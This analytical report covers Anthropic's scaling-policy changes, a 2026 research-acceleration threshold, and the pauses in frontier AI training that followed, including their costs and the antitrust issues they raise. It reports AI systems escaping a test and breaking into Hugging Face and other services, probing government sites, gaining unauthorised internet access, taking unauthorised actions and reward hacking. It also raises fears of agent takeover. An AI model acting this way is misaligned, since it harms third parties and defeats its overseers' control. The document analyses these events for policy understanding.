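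OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google's, but both clauses came after Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on other companies' behaviour. One careless developer, even one that had never published a framework, could therefore give all three a reason to relax those safeguards.

### The case for dropping the pause

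Anthropic's main argument was that if only one company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would, in the new policy's words, "set the pace", while the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor cited an executive's remark to Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's models add 4. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 5 points to 4. The pause makes the world less safe only if, by staying in the race, the careful developer would have cut the rival's 4 points by more than 1, perhaps by inventing safeguards that the rival adopts or by persuading governments to act. Staying might also make the rival hurry, which would strengthen the case for pausing. Anthropic evidently thinks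 its influence reduces risk by more than its models add, but it has an obvious interest in thinking so, and nobody has measured either amount.

The other argument is that the old rule discouraged honesty. Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and they had a reason to say no because saying yes could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests left plenty of room for doubt. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, stronger models were available.

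Research automation was a harder case. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold, along with the promise to make a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risks. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

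This fits the argument that the old rule gave the company a reason to say no. In 2025, though, Anthropic was just as unsure about biological weapons and still adopted the safeguards as a precaution. But the company has written that it could put those safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and that this might not be true of the next level.

### The case against

Many people had understood the pause as a firm promise. Mowshowitz quotes a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He concedes that this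 impression was easy to form and that Anthropic is responsible for it, but notes that the policy had always allowed for revision.

Anthropic had benefited from the impression. Mowshowitz argues that people decided whether to support the company, or work for it, partly based on its promises. He and Habryka both accept that the old policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, and that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later. But they argue that a company that makes a promise it cannot keep should still face consequences for breaking it, and that its next promise will be less credible.

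Mowshowitz's argument is stronger than the possible defense that the promise had been conditional since 2024. The escape clause allowed Anthropic to cross a threshold after a rival had, whereas version 3.0 also lets it cross first. This difference matters because Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world. The Seoul commitment, which Anthropic signed, also weakens the defense because it made no explicit exception for competitors' actions.

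Critics also feared that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks. Google and OpenAI had less left to weaken because they had added competitor clauses about a year earlier. Smaller companies that had copied Anthropic's policy may be more likely to copy the change.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, reached a mixed verdict after starting with a rather negative view. They thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risks would not have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely. They thought it better for Anthropic to openly replace its promise than to keep it and fall behind, or to invoke the escape clause and argue that its extra risk was small even if it wasn't.

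They also thought Anthropic had put too little in its place. The company could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Neither would have been much of a burden. They wrote that if no company can act alone, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

Some critics saw a pattern in Anthropic's assurances. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees assured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI. It later did so, and the Responsible Scaling Policy became the new reason to trust it. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never strictly have promised to stay behind the frontier, but he saw no sign that it had corrected the impression. Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule. Habryka thinks the company should stop building stronger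 models and campaign for a pause, but he doesn't want it to do so because of the policy, since it would then seem to be holding others back after restricting itself by mistake. Mowshowitz trusts a stand that a company takes at the time, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, more than a promise to take one later.

### Shock or steady competition

Version 3.0 took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, but there is little reason to think that one caused the other. Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal that the company had set under the new policy by 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. Anthropic was also resisting the Pentagon that week at the risk of losing billions of dollars, so it was not simply giving in to pressure.

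No rival had forced the change either. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It instead cited slow changes, namely competition, unclear tests and a government more interested in growth than in safety. Karnofsky's campaign began around the time the Trump administration took office, which fits the point about government, though the timing alone is weak evidence.

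Steady competition explains why Anthropic wanted to change the policy, and the progress of its own models probably explains the timing. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until one of its models gets close to a threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic could barely rule out that its models had reached one, and a pause would have interrupted sales that were about to double. The company wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. The United Press and INS used their escape clause in 1935 once Transradio was taking their customers. Anthropic never used its escape clause, and instead rewrote the promise 29 months after making it, before anyone could test it.

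### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy had one main threshold for AI research, which Anthropic revised twice in five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

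Doubling the pace of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, and two such years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To meet the threshold, Anthropic would have to make, or expect to make, about that much progress in one year.

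In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

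METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), after its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

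The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Competition had weakened the pause commitment, and now it also limited the transparency meant to make up for that weakening.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a document for investors, written as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. The third version based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress,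 not on what current models had done. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Zinner thinks counting expectations is sensible because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them.

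The announcement somewhat supports the argument that the old rule discouraged candour. Once reaching a threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had reached one, before it was clear that its models had. But a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk from investors, and this may have influenced the announcement as much as the policy change did.

Version 3.4 did not require a pause at this point. It committed Anthropic to do ambitious security research, record all its important AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, and check systematically whether Claude had dangerous goals. Anthropic also had to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it paid to look for them, and to publish its progress for external review. It had launched the security projects by April and reached the goal of outperforming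 the outsiders, at least for biological weapons, on 6 October.

The recommendations for the whole industry were much more demanding. Under them, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its AI systems would not cause one on their own. Its restrictions should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic was committed to these measures only if one of the two conditions about competitors applied, and Anthropic itself judged whether either did.

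Under the May 2025 policy, a model that could accelerate research this much would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic would have had to show that it had them, pause, or invoke the escape clause. In the policy in force in November 2026, Anthropic said only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the rules did not cover. Twenty days after declaring the threshold met, it stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

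## The slowing of frontier AI training since July 2026

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each interrupted or delayed some of their training. Both companies call this pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safeguards can keep up. The heads of the four largest American developers publicly supported a slower pace in September, but they did not agree on how much slower, and each company made its own decisions about interruptions.

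### The July statement

On 28 July staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison soon counted 1,324. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, senior staff at Google, and Dario Amodei. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

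The signatories asked only that Washington back international work on technical tools and rules for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. They did not promise to slow anything themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

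### OpenAI's August slowdown

Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. On 7 August the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. It also told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

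OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, but smaller training runs continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns.

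Here a written threshold did delay a company's work, six months after Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment. The delay was short, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, with its safeguards switched off, the model had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Altman said in August that he still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones.

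Anthropic at first suggested that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria. Anthropic also called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

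Fortune (2026) reported that both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for results can learn to earn those rewards by cheating or causing harm, which researchers call reward hacking. Because the companies train their models in similar ways, OpenAI's accident suggested that its rivals could have one too.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that companies might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and became harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging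 Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

He had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models could teach them a great deal, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

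- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting in evaluators. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

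According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not say how much their own companies would slow down, or when.

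### OpenAI's 11-day halt

OpenAI paused training again about a week later. Its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A research model had also gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

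OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training. The halt had covered internal use, so OpenAI's researchers had lost their best tools as well as their training runs. This probably made it more disruptive per day than the August halt, though it was shorter.

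If Google had promised to match OpenAI's halt day for day, it could not have relied on the announcement to know when to restart, because the announcement came after a three-week gap.

### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators were now working inside Anthropic, and proposed principles for a law on frontier AI. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage that attracted the most attention, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, before reinforcement learning and other refinements.

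Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's own pauses in the summer had all followed an incident. The delay applied to one training run and did not halt all research, so headlines such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described it more accurately than those that called it a pause.

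Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. OpenAI had promised in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to publish concrete proposals for pacing frontier AI "soon". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies or their leaders said | What had happened by early December |
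|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff ask the US government to support tools for pacing | A White House accord backs steps like embedded evaluators, and the US moves to set up an incident hotline with China |
| 18 August | OpenAI will require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training | Two-week pause over, Astra models on sale |
| 12 September | Anthropic will let in outside evaluators | Evaluators at work |
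| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis support a slower pace | OpenAI halts for 11 days after a new incident |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Delay under way |

The companies kept releasing models throughout. By early December, the strongest models on sale to the public were GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, all released after the July statement.

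### What a pause costs

In November METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do it if the model succeeds half the time. If one company's progress stops completely for t days while its rivals carry on, it gives up growth equal to 2^(t/110) − 1 times the task length its models could handle when progress stopped.

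| Length of a complete halt | Growth given up | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 6% |
| 14 days | 9% | 8% |
| 42 days | 30% | 23% |

If two companies start with models that can do 27-hour tasks and one stops for six weeks, the other reaches about 35 hours in that time, and the first is still six weeks behind when it restarts. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A complete six-week halt would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

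But Anthropic was not stopping completely. Its researchers could still improve their methods and use the computers reserved for the delayed run for other work, and the run would start in January with whatever they had learned. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. By the formula above, a halt of two to three days loses less than 2 percent of growth, rather than 30 percent.

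Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues as before. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. That would raise the figure, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. It is probably much closer to 2 percent than to 30.

The waiting period could matter more than the delay, even though it is shorter, because it applies to each new model rather than to a single run. It therefore slows every round of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about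 two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

OpenAI's new monitoring is also a continuing expense. The company estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By contrast, the July incident investigation was a tiny expense relative to OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss, which was $12.3 billion, according to 刘. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing used in the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

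A pause in training doesn't immediately reduce sales, because customers keep paying for existing models, but it hurts later if rivals release better ones. OpenAI had more to fear from this than Anthropic did. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and 刘 reports that some of OpenAI's investors were already disappointed.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

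Halting together would hurt each company less than halting alone, because its American rivals would not gain on it. But the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have applied it to agreements much like the bakers' Sunday pact. In 1989 the Federal Trade Commission ruled against Detroit car dealers who had agreed to close on Saturdays and some weekday evenings, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding.

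Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an engineers' society told the US Supreme Court that it had barred its members from bidding against one another on price because competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance with common safety standards, since courts often accept industry standards that leave companies free to compete in other ways.

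Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. That month, the Associated Press reported Altman as saying that safety work need not wait for a waiver. He was right about anything a company does alone, including every halt and delay so far. But without a waiver, a company risks violating antitrust law if it makes its own slowdown conditional on a promise from its rivals.

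On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. They must show an agreement, not just similar behaviour, a distinction the Supreme Court stressed in 2007. Four executives endorsing one essay in nine hours does look coordinated, but they named no limits, and their companies then acted differently and at different times. OpenAI halted in September after an incident of its own, and Anthropic's delay came two months later. On these facts the suit looks weak, though it may still make company lawyers nervous about meetings.

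The members of the 1933 Biltmore plan left it unsigned because of the same worry, but they still ended up in court. AI companies have no written agreement, signed or unsigned.

Asking the government to act is much safer, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. The July statement and Amodei's proposals for legislation were both requests of this kind. A law that set a speed limit would solve the problem completely, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Japan's car makers had similar protection in 1981 because their government ordered them to limit exports to the United States.

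In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would give a company deciding whether to join talks less protection than an exemption would. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Only Congress could give companies full protection, and too broad an exemption might let them agree on prices as well as on safety.

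### China, open-weight models and the White House

If American companies all slowed down together, they would keep their positions relative to one another but lose ground to Chinese developers. Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change in attitude in China. Amodei therefore wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger American security.

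He puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. At METR's rate of progress, task length grows about threefold in six months and about tenfold in 12. That is a large lead, but shorter than the extra year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. By his own figures, the American companies cannot gain all the time he wants unless China also slows down or its developers fall further behind. He therefore supports keeping export controls on advanced chips, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he backs to tighten them.

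Lifland thinks the mismatch is far worse. He expects that ensuring the safety of AI much smarter than people would take many years, not one or two, so no plausible lead would be enough without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate hard. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that careful work can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Studying existing models can't settle that, because both men are worried about much stronger ones.

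A pause has no effect on open-weight models that are already public, since nobody can recall them. Future ones may depend partly on the American companies. Willison reports that shortly before the July statement, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, withholding new ones will slow them too, and a pause in releases will shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause. Delaying pretraining will slow them only from the date when the delayed model would have come out.

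The White House has encouraged some of this without requiring it. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and he praised it for moving to set up a hotline with China to report incidents. Pachocki had said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace across companies and countries. A hotline helps governments learn about accidents, but neither side can use it to check how fast the other is training.

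### Public relations and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would prove that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping rules in its own favour) or an election stunt. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that critics had made similar points about the July statement, calling it virtue signalling and naive about China and saying that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The newsletter thought these criticisms had merit but still took the argument as a hopeful sign.

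The companies had reasons to look careful. Members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A safety pause can also hide disappointing results. 刘 quotes an online comment that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that went badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

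Anthropic's delay is evidence against part of Sacks's challenge, because the company acted alone, after the election, and with no new accident to explain away. The law Amodei proposed is also hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Companies seeking protection from regulation usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei opposing both provisions. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability.

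In a stronger version of the capture theory, a leading company benefits if everyone slows down together because it keeps its lead. That would give Anthropic a commercial reason to support coordination even if it were wrong about the danger. It would not explain why Anthropic delayed its own model while others carried on. But if Lifland is right that the delay set Anthropic back only a few days, it was an easy way to gain credibility, and it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a delay that lost it customers.

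Embedded evaluators could help settle such doubts because they can see what the company actually stopped. But their value depends on what they are allowed to publish, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's autumn assessment.

### Shocks that could end the slowdown

Accidents started the slowdown. The Hugging Face incident, Claude's unauthorised actions and OpenAI's September incident made the companies see their own work as more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shock that raises a shared risk can make holding back worthwhile. Anthropic's November delay is the only interruption that did not follow an accident at the company, and even then Amodei's fears dated from July. If a year passes without another serious incident, people at every company will find it harder to argue for spending money on caution.

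The greatest danger to the slowdown is probably a sudden advance by one developer. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google gave up its caution within ten weeks, before it could measure any loss. American developers are a few months apart, and a model that put one of them a doubling ahead would open a gap of 3.6 months, as large as most of the current leads. The others would find it very hard to justify another six-week delay. They might also not know whether the leader had skipped its safeguards or had a good idea, and would be tempted to assume it had skipped them.

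A major cyberattack could strengthen or weaken support for the slowdown. If a company's own model caused it, the case for slowing down would be stronger than ever. If criminals or a foreign state used an open-weight model, governments might want defenders to get the strongest American models as fast as possible. In October, OpenAI argued that there was a brief "defender's window" in which rapid advances in AI could help defenders more than attackers. The H7N9 outbreak and the laboratory accidents a year later likewise pushed flu research in opposite directions.

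Stock-market listings add a steadier pressure. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October. Under the terms in its filing, a company controlled by the founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so new shareholders could not vote to end a delay. But they could sell, as Alphabet's investors did after the Bard error in 2023. A fall in the share price would also hurt employees who own shares, and Anthropic needs their support to keep choosing caution.
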